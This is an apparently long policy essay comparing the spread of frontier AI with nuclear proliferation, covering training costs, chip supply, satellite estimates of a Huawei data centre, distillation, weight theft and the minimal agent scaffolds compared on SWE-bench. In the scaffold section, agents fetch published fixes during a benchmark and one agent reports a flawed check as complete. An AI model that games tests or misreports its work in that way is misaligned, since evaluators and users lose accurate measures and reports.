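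The largest run whose size is publicly known produced Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. It took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Epoch AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use a formula that turns operations into dollars:

cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. For Nvidia's H800 chip, Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second, utilisation of 15 to 35 percent in the main part of training, and a rent of $1.50 to $3 an hour. With the cheapest combination, Grok 4 would have cost about $600 million:

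5 × 10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.35 × 3,600) ≈ 400 million chip-hours

400 million × $1.50 ≈ $600 million

The most expensive combination gives $2.8 billion. The lower figure is probably closer, because Denain and Wu chose low utilisation to reflect the H800's slower memory and connections compared with the otherwise similar H100, and because a company that owns its chips doesn't pay a rental provider's profit.

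The final training run is a small part of what a developer spends on research. Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period | Research compute ($ millions) | Share spent on final runs | Final runs ($ millions) |
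|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | 5,000 | 9.6% | 480 |
| Z.ai | mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 216 | 12.3% | 27 |
| MiniMax | late 2024 to late 2025 | 141 | 22.6% | 32 |

The rest went to trial runs at various sizes, synthetic training data, and models the companies never released. The Manhattan Project had similar expenses when it built three kinds of enrichment plant because nobody knew which would work best. Iraq later revived one of the methods the Americans had shown to work, and a company that follows the leaders in AI can likewise skip some of the experiments.

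If followers save money this way, final runs should take up a larger share of their research budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai doesn't. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for one video model, and it falls to about 12 percent without that model's family. Denain and Wu think three companies are too few to settle the question.

Anthropic's expenses for 2025 were about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for training, according to press reports compiled by Epoch AI. Its spending has risen very fast since. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026), which cites the company's filing. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts compute spending for all of 2023 at $433 million.

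At the current rate, Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on computing. That is about as much as the entire Manhattan Project, which cost $30 billion in 2012 prices, or somewhat more in today's. But the comparison makes training look harder than it is, because Anthropic uses many of its chips to answer customers' questions.

Epoch AI couldn't separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses, but the filing sets a ceiling on them. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion for that quarter and an operating loss of $567 million, so total costs were about $17.6 billion:

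17.6 − 9.9 = $7.7 billion for everything except compute and infrastructure

Pay can't have exceeded $7.7 billion and was presumably much less, since that sum also covered marketing, offices and everything else. So the company spends more on chips than on people. But some countries may find it harder to get the people than the money, as with the physicists of the 1940s.

### Who can afford it

Epoch AI estimates that five companies were at the frontier of computing in late 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were probably in front, followed by Meta, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments for future computing at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion the company has raised from investors.

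Epoch AI estimates that the five leaders together probably used less than half of the world's supply of AI chips at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent. The other chips belong to many owners who bought them for other purposes, so a newcomer would have to outbid existing users or persuade a government or a cloud company to pool them.

The most capable developers outside this group are in China, and they have far less money and far fewer chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the AI computing power added worldwide by chip sales since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

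### Horinger and Colossus 2

A Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is probably one of China's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity from satellite photographs and compares it with that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye counted the cooling towers on the roofs and worked out how much power the buildings could use. They left out one group of buildings that had too little cooling for AI chips. They could tell that some of the other buildings were running from water vapour above a tower and coloured smears that its spinning fans left in an image. They then worked out from Huawei's sales which chips were probably inside.

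Horinger has an estimated 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent in capacity to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, or about 7 percent of Colossus 2. The true figure could be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Of the other Chinese sites examined, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

The Grok 4 estimate gives a sense of what this gap means. Suppose that each site did nothing else, ran without interruption, and achieved the same 35 percent utilisation:

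Horinger: 400 million ÷ 81,000 ≈ 4,900 hours, or about 7 months

Colossus 2: one-fourteenth of that, or about 15 days

At 15 percent utilisation, the largest known training run would take about 16 months on Horinger and 5 weeks on Colossus 2. Horinger could therefore repeat that run, though slowly. At the higher utilisation, a run five times larger, which is one year's growth at the recent rate, would take nearly three years on Horinger and about two and a half months on Colossus 2.

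The hardware takes longer to assemble than the model takes to train. Huawei has installed chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s at Horinger, at a capital cost of $6.4 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), which projects growth to only 141,000 by early 2028. Chip production is a tighter constraint than money or electricity. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) calculate that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia, because its chips are weaker and it makes fewer of them. It is especially short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, Epoch AI expects its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

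Still, Chinese companies do train large models at home. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, which would be less than half the number at Horinger. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* tests whether Meituan's claim is plausible. Others have got round the export controls. Trade data suggest that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

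Horinger is also good evidence that outsiders can detect the capacity to train a frontier model. Foreign governments knew about South Africa's enrichment plant but couldn't tell how much weapons material it had made. Two researchers could estimate Horinger's capacity to within about a factor of two from commercial photographs, though they couldn't tell which models Huawei's customers were training there. A state could make even capacity harder to judge by disguising the cooling equipment.

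### Why the barrier falls

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, with better training methods, better data and better model designs. Suppose that the computing needed for a fixed capability shrinks by a factor f each year. If the capability first needed an amount C, then after t years it needs

C ÷ f^t

f is hard to measure because a company that adopts a better method usually also adds chips and data. The table uses f = 3, so the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. It starts from Grok 4 and holds the price of computing constant. The last column shows the largest training run if it keeps growing fivefold a year, Epoch AI's estimate of the trend since 2020.

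| Years later | Operations for the same capability | Cost of the run | Operations for a frontier run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | $600 million | 5 × 10^26 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | $200 million | 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | $67 million | 1.3 × 10^28 |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | $22 million | 6.3 × 10^28 |

After three years, a company could match the original model for $22 million, but matching the new frontier would take more than 3,000 times as much computing. If a model becomes dangerous at some fixed level of ability, the number of organisations that can train a dangerous one therefore keeps growing. For a government worried about who has the best model, however, the number of organisations that can compete will shrink for as long as the trend continues.

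Training costs can't keep rising at this rate indefinitely. Sastry and colleagues cite a projection that, if the trends of early 2024 continued, training one leading system in 2032 would cost about 2.2 percent of US national income, similar to the yearly cost of the Apollo moon programme.

A smaller f would slow the fall without stopping it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose a systemic risk, and gives their developers extra duties. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, criticises the threshold for being static in a fast-moving field. Grok 4 used 50 times as much, so an equally capable model would slip under the line once f^t reached 50:

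f = 2: 5.6 years

f = 3: 3.6 years

f = 5: 2.4 years

Nothing comparable has happened to fissile material, since cheaper centrifuges don't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Sastry and colleagues conclude that controls on compute can influence when a capability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. They suggest using the delay to prepare.

The fall is less automatic than the formula implies. A newcomer benefits from a better training method only after learning about it, and companies keep many of their methods secret. They discover these methods through experiments that take up most of their research budgets. If the leading companies stopped experimenting or guarded their methods better, f would be smaller for everyone else.

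### Models that anyone can download

For most people, the cheapest way to get a capable model is to wait for somebody to publish one. Lee and Barry, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, found in October 2026 that open-weight models were 6 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, one of the two Chinese companies in Denain and Wu's comparison. The lag may differ in other fields, and an open model that matches an older closed one on tests may still be less reliable in use.

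Falling computing requirements explain only part of this short lag. With f = 3, a delay of six and a half months reduces the requirement to about 55 percent of the original:

1 ÷ 3^(6.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 0.55

Yet OpenAI spent 23 times as much on research computing in 2024 as Z.ai did in the year to mid-2025. Unless Z.ai's budget has grown enormously since then, it must have saved money in other ways too, such as by learning from the leaders which ideas work.

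The supply of open models depends on companies' choices, which could change. Chinese developers publish most of their models and earn money from sources such as paid access and cloud services. A government could forbid publication, or a company could decide that its best model is too valuable to give away. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) expect that developers will, by default, keep releasing highly capable models. They consider this extremely unsafe, mainly because of what malicious users could do with the models. If releases stopped, the models already published would remain available but would fall further and further behind the frontier.

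### Copying a model through its answers

A company can also train its own model to imitate a better one, a technique known as distillation. It sends the better model many questions, records the replies, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic has disclosed that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models. Two other Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Moonshot, took fewer, according to Denain and Wu.

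Distillation is cheap compared with the research it replaces. Even at ten cents per exchange, an assumed price, 13 million exchanges would have cost $1.3 million, less than 1 percent of MiniMax's yearly spending on research computing. But distillation doesn't yield the other model's weights, so MiniMax still needed its own model to train, chips to train it on, and people who knew how to train it.

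In this respect, distillation is more like stealing centrifuge designs than stealing uranium. The information Khan took from the Netherlands saved Pakistan years of research, but Pakistan still had to build its plants and enrich its own uranium.

Distillation is hard for developers to prevent, because competitors can learn from the same answers that customers pay for. Developers can look for accounts that send suspiciously many questions and close them, which makes copying slower and more expensive. They also can't easily prove afterwards that a competitor copied their model. GLM-5, an earlier Z.ai model, often identifies itself as Claude, which might suggest that Z.ai trained it on Claude's answers. But it might also have learned to do this from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

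### Stolen weights

Theft is the only way to get a closed model's exact weights without the owner's consent. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. The thief could be an employee, a hacker or a foreign intelligence service. Barnett and Scher list strong security for weights among the problems researchers still have to solve.

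Some strategists would even want security to have limits. Barnett and Scher examine a scheme in which rival states deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. The scheme would need security strong enough to keep model weights from terrorists but weak enough for governments to see into one another's projects. They consider it an open question whether companies will end up at that level.

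A theft of weights may also go unnoticed, because the owner still has the original and nobody can count the copies. Nuclear inspectors weigh material and compare the result with the records, so a shortfall alerts them. When the IAEA lost track of Iran's uranium in 2025, it at least knew how much it was looking for.

As long as open models are only half a year behind, stealing a model from a leading developer puts the thief ahead by about that long. That might matter a lot to a state in a close race, particularly if the model isn't on sale yet. A criminal group could wait for a comparable open model instead.

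Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, because anyone who obtains the weights can skip the expensive training stage, while someone with a leaked bomb design still needs fissile material. They see this as a reason for strong cybersecurity and for rules that take effect before very capable weights are widely available, unlike nuclear controls, which mostly came after a crisis.

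Their argument holds for training. But the weights are useless without chips, so the argument also depends on their claim that running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

### The hardware to run a copy

For a single copy, that claim is plainly true. A model runs well only if its weights fit into the fast memory of the chips. A server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has enough for a model of about a trillion weights, stored at one byte each:

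memory: 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes

weights: 1,000 gigabytes

This leaves 128 gigabytes for the text the model is working on. The website longform.social likewise estimates that such a server can economically run models of about 0.6 to 1 trillion weights. Companies don't usually reveal how large their closed models are, and a model several times this size would need several linked servers.

At the rents that Denain and Wu used, a server with eight chips costs $105,000 to $210,000 a year:

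8 × 8,760 hours × $1.50 ≈ $105,000

8 × 8,760 hours × $3 ≈ $210,000

The H200 has more memory than the chip they had in mind, so renting it may cost more. Even so, running one copy for a year costs thousands of times less than the $600 million training run. The server draws about 10 kilowatts, judging by the similar H100 machine that Sastry and colleagues described, and no satellite would detect it.

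Running thousands of agents takes far more hardware. One chip can run several agents at once, and the number depends on the size of the model, the length of the agents' tasks and how fast they have to be. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run at once on all the chips that can be built with the memory shipped from 2025 to 2027. For the most capable models, the estimate is 33 to 171 million agents, as reported in *The finances of AI*. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient open-weight model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion, or 11 to 58 times as many.

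The table assumes 10,000 agents working nonstop and uses three invented figures for agents per chip, chosen to span roughly that range.

| Agents per chip | Chips | Power (megawatts) | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 12.8 | $131–263 million |
| 5 | 2,000 | 2.6 | $26–53 million |
| 50 | 200 | 0.3 | $2.6–5.3 million |

Because agents can run around the clock, each supplies as many hours a week as about four full-time employees. On the middle assumption, 10,000 agents would cost roughly $600 to $1,300 a year for every full-time worker's worth of hours, though their work may be worse or better than a person's. Most medium-sized companies could afford a fleet on the bottom row. Only a large company or a state could comfortably afford one on the top row, which would need as many chips as some data centres hold.

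### Chips after the weights have spread

Chips are scarce now, even for rich companies. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the largest cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion in 2026 and still not buy enough chips. About half of Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill was for short-term contracts, priced well above long-term ones.

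The shortage is at least as bad in China. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026). DeepSeek, which gives away its own model weights, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia for inference (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). In raw numbers, that is more chips than Cottier and Bye think are running at Horinger.

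The spread of weights hasn't made chips plentiful, and it probably makes them scarcer, since everyone who downloads a model needs something to run it on. Greater efficiency hasn't relieved the shortage so far either. Li calculated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing could support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. Users responded to cheaper computing by using much more of it, which economists call the Jevons paradox.

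The shortage could end, because new computing capacity is doubling every nine months. Li and Bye think the supply of chips might even exceed demand, leaving more agents than there is work for. Their forecast assumes that data centres open on time and that memory, the current bottleneck in chip production, arrives as planned.

The shortage, while it lasts, limits how many agents someone can run but hardly affects whether they can run any. A state that wants millions of agents needs whole data centres, which it has to buy from a few suppliers and which others can see. Someone who wants a handful needs only one server, and can already do a lot with it. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 worked out by itself how to break into six versions of the Firefox web browser, for about $1,000 per version. At the rental prices used here, $1,000 would hire an eight-chip server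 for two to four days.

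## How hard is it to turn a trained model into an agent?

A trained model running on a server turns text into more text. Making it an agent takes a scaffold, which can be as simple as a short loop. An agent built on a loop of about 100 lines fixes real software faults nearly as well as commercial products do. It falls further behind on some larger jobs, and none of the scaffolds that researchers compared in 2026 made agents dependable at long professional tasks.

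### The loop

Educated Guesswork's *Let's build a tool-using agent* gives the code for a small scaffold that looks for a command in each of the model's replies and runs it. In outline:

```
text = the goal + a description of each tool
repeat up to 50 times:
    reply = model(text)
    text = text + reply
    if reply contains no command:
        show reply to the user
        stop
    result = run the command
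    text = text + result
```

The scaffold sends the whole text each time because the model keeps no memory between calls. The 50-round limit, which was not in the original code, is there in case a model never stops issuing commands.

In the example task, the user asks the model to turn on the heat if the living room is below 40 degrees Celsius. The scaffold offers one tool that reads the temperature and another that turns on the heat.

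| Round | What the model writes | What the scaffold does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A command to read the living-room temperature | Runs it and adds the result, 25, to the text |
| 2 | A command to turn on the heat | Runs it and adds a confirmation that the heat is on |
| 3 | A sentence reporting the temperature and the heating | Finds no command, shows the sentence and stops |

The thermometer and heater were simulated. The first tool always returned 25, and the second always returned the same sentence. Connecting real devices would mean rewriting the tools but not the loop. The loop could also search the web or make payments if a programmer supplied the tools.

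The example ran on Mistral Small, a model with only about 20 billion weights, and didn't always work. When the user's request didn't mention the heating tool, the model read the temperature and then explained how to adjust a thermostat by hand. When the heating tool returned an empty result, the model turned on the heat and then wrote that it had no access to tools. The loop was the same every time, and Educated Guesswork expected a stronger model to do better.

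### A hundred lines of Python

mini-SWE-agent is this loop with a single tool, a computer's command line. That one tool is enough to read and edit files, run tests and start other programs. The team behind SWE-agent, an earlier and more elaborate scaffold for programming, wrote the core of mini-SWE-agent in about 100 lines of Python, with a little more code to connect it to a model and a computer.

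The usual test for such agents is SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of 500 real bugs from open-source software. The agent receives the project's code and a description of the bug and has to fix it. Automatic tests then check the fix. Human reviewers confirmed that the problems were clear and solvable, according to SWE-bench.

mini-SWE-agent solved 65 percent of the problems with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, a result that SWE-bench announced in July 2025. Anthropic had reported 70 percent for the same model with its own scaffold, which it never published. The SWE-agent developers had spent more than a year on their elaborate scaffold and wrote that they were "pretty stunned" at how well the small one did. They thought it worked because companies had begun to train models for this kind of task.

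Other groups have since run the small scaffold with newer models. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives two of the scores below, and Vals AI, a company that tests models, gives another. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) gives the most recent score, which covers 391 of the 500 problems.

| Model | Solved with mini-SWE-agent | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
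| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | SWE-agent |
| Gemini 3 Pro | over 74% | SWE-agent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.0% | Vals AI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | Liu and Han |

The score rose by 40 points while the scaffold hardly changed. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because version 2 of mini-SWE-agent changed how the model issues commands and the last row leaves out more than 100 problems. Some older scores may also be too high. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, those using DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published repair in 71 percent of attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off the network.

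On the same 391 problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 95.1 percent with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming product. The lead of the maker's scaffold has therefore shrunk from 5 points to 2, but there was also less left to gain. As a share of the small scaffold's failures, the lead has grown:

2025: 5 ÷ 35 = 14 percent fewer failures

2026: 2 ÷ 6.9 = 29 percent fewer failures

The 2026 difference may be due to chance, since it isn't statistically significant after Liu and Han correct for the number of comparisons they made. Claude Code had no lead on the 45 hardest problems. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of them in three runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 37 and OpenCode, an open-source product, solved 38.

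### Swapping the scaffold and swapping the model

A fair comparison of scaffolds must use the same model in each one and account for how much scores vary by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, cited by Liu and Han, repeated unchanged set-ups ten times on SWE-bench Verified and got scores up to 6 points apart. Most published comparisons rely on a single run of each model and scaffold pairing, so a 5-point gain could easily be noise.

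Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest problems, they counted how many outcomes changed between success and failure from one run to another.

| What changed between the two runs | Outcomes that flipped (median) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 13% |
| The scaffold | 13% |
| The model | 26% |

Changing the scaffold made no more difference than running the same agent again. Agents with the same model also edited largely the same files, whichever scaffold they used. Each of the three scaffolds did best with two of the seven models, and two scaffolds tied on the remaining model.

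A set of 45 problems is too small to reveal modest differences. Even a true gap of 13 points would show up only about half the time. On a larger set of up to 445 problems, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart on average. The clearest exception was OpenCode with Qwen3.8-27B, which trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points. The likely cause is that OpenCode didn't ask the model to continue when a reply hit the length limit.

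Three other studies tested different combinations of models and scaffolds. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) used professional tasks from 55 fields, *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) used 50 command-line tasks, and *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 274 general work tasks. The table shows the gap between the best and worst score, in percentage points for the first two studies and in points out of 100 for the third.

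| Study | Same model, different scaffolds | Same scaffold, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 4.9 and 7.2 | 16.8 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Yao and colleagues | 5.0 to 9.5 for nine models, 39.2 for the tenth | 10.9 to 14.8 for five scaffolds, 32.9 and 45.6 for two |

The model mattered more than the scaffold in all three, but these ranges overstate the difference. A range tends to widen with more items, and Sun and colleagues compared twelve models but only five scaffolds in one case and three in the other. Their models also ranged from weak to strong, while the scaffolds were all competitive.

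Their results also show a larger scaffold effect, which their comparison leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 20.5 percent of the tasks in OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, but only 7.2 percent in Codex, OpenAI's own programming product. In OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 and its successor GPT-5.5 were less than a percentage point apart. The choice of scaffold can therefore matter more than the choice between two good models.

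*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), from METR, a group that tests AI models, compares scaffolds by the length of task an agent can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the work takes a human. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in a plain loop, and GPT-5 in Codex and in a METR scaffold where copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes one.

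METR then resampled the results many times to see how often each scaffold would win. Claude Code beat the plain loop in 50.7 percent of the samples, no better than a coin toss, and Codex beat METR's scaffold in 14.5 percent. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens, but this barely changed its result. The commercial products may have been at a disadvantage because they were designed for users who check on work in progress, and the test had no user.

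Researchers have also removed parts of commercial scaffolds and found little effect. Liu and Han took away Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and also tried a release from a year earlier. In each case, Claude Opus 5 scored within one problem of its usual result on the 45 hardest problems. Sun and colleagues stripped OpenClaw of its scheduling, messaging channels, skills and plug-ins and rewrote the rest in Python. With GPT-5.5, the reduced version passed 23.0 percent of their tasks and the full version passed 21.1 percent.

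The scaffold has a larger effect on cost than on the success rate. With the model GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost three to four times as much per attempt as OpenCode and didn't solve detectably more problems. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions at every step, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. Vats and Golev found a 40-fold difference between scaffolds in tokens per solved task, though part of it may come from differences in how scaffolds count tokens. Someone running thousands of agents on rented chips would notice the difference in cost much more than a two-point difference in the success rate.

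### Large gaps

Other researchers report much larger effects from scaffolds. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which solved 45.9 percent of SWE-bench Pro, another set of software problems, in a standard scaffold and 55.4 percent in Claude Code. *Mingbird* (2026), which describes a scaffold for small models, cites an experiment by Starace that found gaps of up to 28 points on GAIA, a test of general assistants.

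The largest gap between scaffolds, nearly 48 points, comes from Princeton's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine models on nine benchmarks. On a 50-problem sample of SWE-bench Verified, SWE-agent did better than the team's own general-purpose scaffold in 11 of 12 comparisons. The *SWE-bench Verified Mini* leaderboard lists OpenAI's o4-mini at 54 percent in one scaffold and 6 percent in the other, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 72 and 40 percent.

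When a model solves half the problems in one scaffold and almost none in another, the second scaffold probably isn't working properly with that model. Kapoor and colleagues warn that scaffolds can fail silently. On three other benchmarks, they found that agents had hit an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in about 40 percent of failed tasks. Liu and Han cite a similar case from Zheng and colleagues, in which one scaffold scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4 percent with a full one.

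The 39-point gap that Yao and colleagues found also came from poor results in particular scaffolds. Qwen3.8-27B scored 58 to 65 in five scaffolds, but only 34 in Nanobot and 26 in Goose. A poor scaffold can make a capable model perform badly, and this seems to explain the largest gaps better than good scaffolds greatly improving weak models.

A good model and a good scaffold can still work badly together. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 92.3 percent of first attempts with Claude Code but only 69.8 percent with Codex, while GLM-5.1's results varied by less than a point across four scaffolds. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues recorded more than 52,000 attempts and found that the ranking of scaffolds changed with both the model and the benchmark. A newcomer may therefore need to try several scaffolds, but many are free to download.

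The best evidence that elaborate scaffolds help strong models comes from *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper used ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program from scratch to match an existing one that it can run and observe. It added five components to mini-SWE-agent, including dedicated file tools, a to-do list and helper agents.

| Scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
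|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 42.9 | 45.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent with five added components | 50.3 | 51.4 |
| OpenCode | 51.7 | 52.5 |
| Claude Code | 52.3 | 52.8 |

The commercial-style products scored 7 to 9 points higher than the simple loop. On SWE-bench Pro, where the same two models repaired software faults, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by only 2.7 and 0.6 points. Scaffolds probably matter more on long, open-ended jobs, where an agent has to decide what to investigate and when it has done enough. But Hu and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning, so the gain could differ in ordinary use.

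In one case, the agent had to recreate jq, a program for processing data. With the simple loop, it ran the original 133 times but missed much of what the program did, and its version passed 25 percent of the tests. With the extended scaffold, it ran the original 43 times and passed 68 percent.

More engineering didn't always help. With Qwen3.7-Max, file tools added 4.6 points and helpers with task-specific roles added 5.9. General-purpose helpers lowered the score, and condensing earlier text to save space lowered it by 4.9 points, probably because the agent lost details it needed later. The five components together still produced about four-fifths of Claude Code's gain, so most of the advantage came from a few features that a small team could build.

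### What production agents add

In *Build an Autonomous Agent Using This Simple Recipe!*, the AI researcher and teacher Andrew Ng tells beginners that a few lines of code now produce a "highly autonomous, moderately capable, and highly unreliable agent". He adds that almost all commercially valuable agents need much more code to guide them step by step, though he expects them to need less as models improve.

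Zhang and colleagues divide a scaffold's work into six jobs: turning raw results into something the model can use, choosing what text to send it, deciding when to retry or stop, running the actions, saving memory and files, and enforcing permissions and budgets. The nine-line loop does the first five very crudely and does almost nothing to enforce permissions and budgets.

Choosing what to send becomes difficult on long tasks, because the text eventually exceeds what the model can read. According to Sun and colleagues, products first clear out old tool results, then have a model summarise the earlier steps, and cut text off only as a last resort. mini-SWE-agent has no such feature. With Qwen3.8-27B, it ran out of room on 11 of Liu and Han's 45 hardest problems, while the other two scaffolds lost at most one attempt this way. But agents using the other scaffolds also failed most of those 11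 problems.

Permissions matter because some mistakes are far worse than others. Kapoor and colleagues found agents that booked a flight with the wrong credit card. Such an agent scores zero on a benchmark, the same as one that gives up, but a business would want a rule requiring someone to confirm the payment. Much of the engineering in a commercial agent protects its users and their customers in this way, and someone who doesn't care about such damage could leave it out.

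Even the established products often leave work unfinished. Yao and colleagues found that agents earned at least 80 percent of the credit in about half of their attempts and full credit in only a quarter. In one task, the agent had to collect documents from several people. It downloaded one person's revised CV, overlooked a declaration that was still valid, and sent a needless reminder. The agent's final check covered only the files it had already downloaded, so it found nothing wrong. The same model completed the task correctly in another scaffold.

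A better scaffold would have prevented that mistake, but many others seem to come from the model itself. Sun and colleagues traced 47 percent of Claude Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to a bad plan or giving up early, 31 percent to missing knowledge or invented information, and 22 percent to faulty execution. Another AI model sorted the failures, so the shares are rough. The best set-up in their study fully passed only 24 percent of the tasks.

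Trying again is a cheap alternative to better engineering, but it helps less than one might expect. Suppose an agent solves half of a set of problems. If each attempt were a matter of luck, half of the outcomes would flip between two runs:

2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50 percent

Liu and Han found that the outcome changed between attempts on 13 percent of problems, so agents mostly succeed and fail on the same problems each time. A second attempt at every problem would solve about another 6.5 percent, because half of those changes are from failure to success. Many scaffold improvements bring a similar gain, but a second attempt only helps if there is some way to tell which attempt worked.

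### Compared with finishing a weapon

The physicists in the Nth Country Experiment spent about three person-years on a design that nobody could test without plutonium and a factory. A programmer can write the agent loop in a day and watch it work or fail within minutes. At Anthropic's list prices, one attempt at a hard SWE-bench problem with Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 40 cents, so a complete run of all 45 cost less than $20:

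45 × $0.42 = $18.90

Engineers can therefore turn a scaffold design into a working product very quickly. In Harney and colleagues' model, a state that steals its enriched uranium still needs years to make and assemble the other components. A good scaffold only has to be built once, and then anyone can copy it. OpenCode, which is open source, scored within a point of Claude Code on ProgramBench.

Copying also removes the need for much of the tacit knowledge. The SWE-agent developers worked on an elaborate scaffold for more than a year before they learned how little code an agent needs, and anyone can now read the 100 lines that resulted.

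Fitting an agent to a particular job is the closest parallel to weapon engineering. A company has to connect the agent to its own records, decide what it may do without asking, and test it on the company's own cases. A downloaded scaffold does none of this. Kapoor and colleagues found that connecting agents to a single benchmark could take a person-week before they built shared software for it. None of these studies measured the effort behind a complete commercial agent, which could be many person-years. Ben Sghaier and colleagues, whom Liu and Han cite, found that popular scaffolds had more than two releases a day. But when they tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold with the same model, the score didn't rise significantly and token use nearly doubled.

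Better models also reduce the remaining work, as the rising scores of mini-SWE-agent show, whereas better uranium doesn't supply a weapon's other components. How much of the work is necessary depends on how serious a failure would be. A state with material for one bomb can't accept a device that works one time in four. That success rate may be good enough for someone who can easily check an agent's results and loses little when it fails. An agent that handles a company's payments has to be far more reliable, so much of the engineering remains after the loop works.

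## Does the ability to act come from the scaffold or from training?

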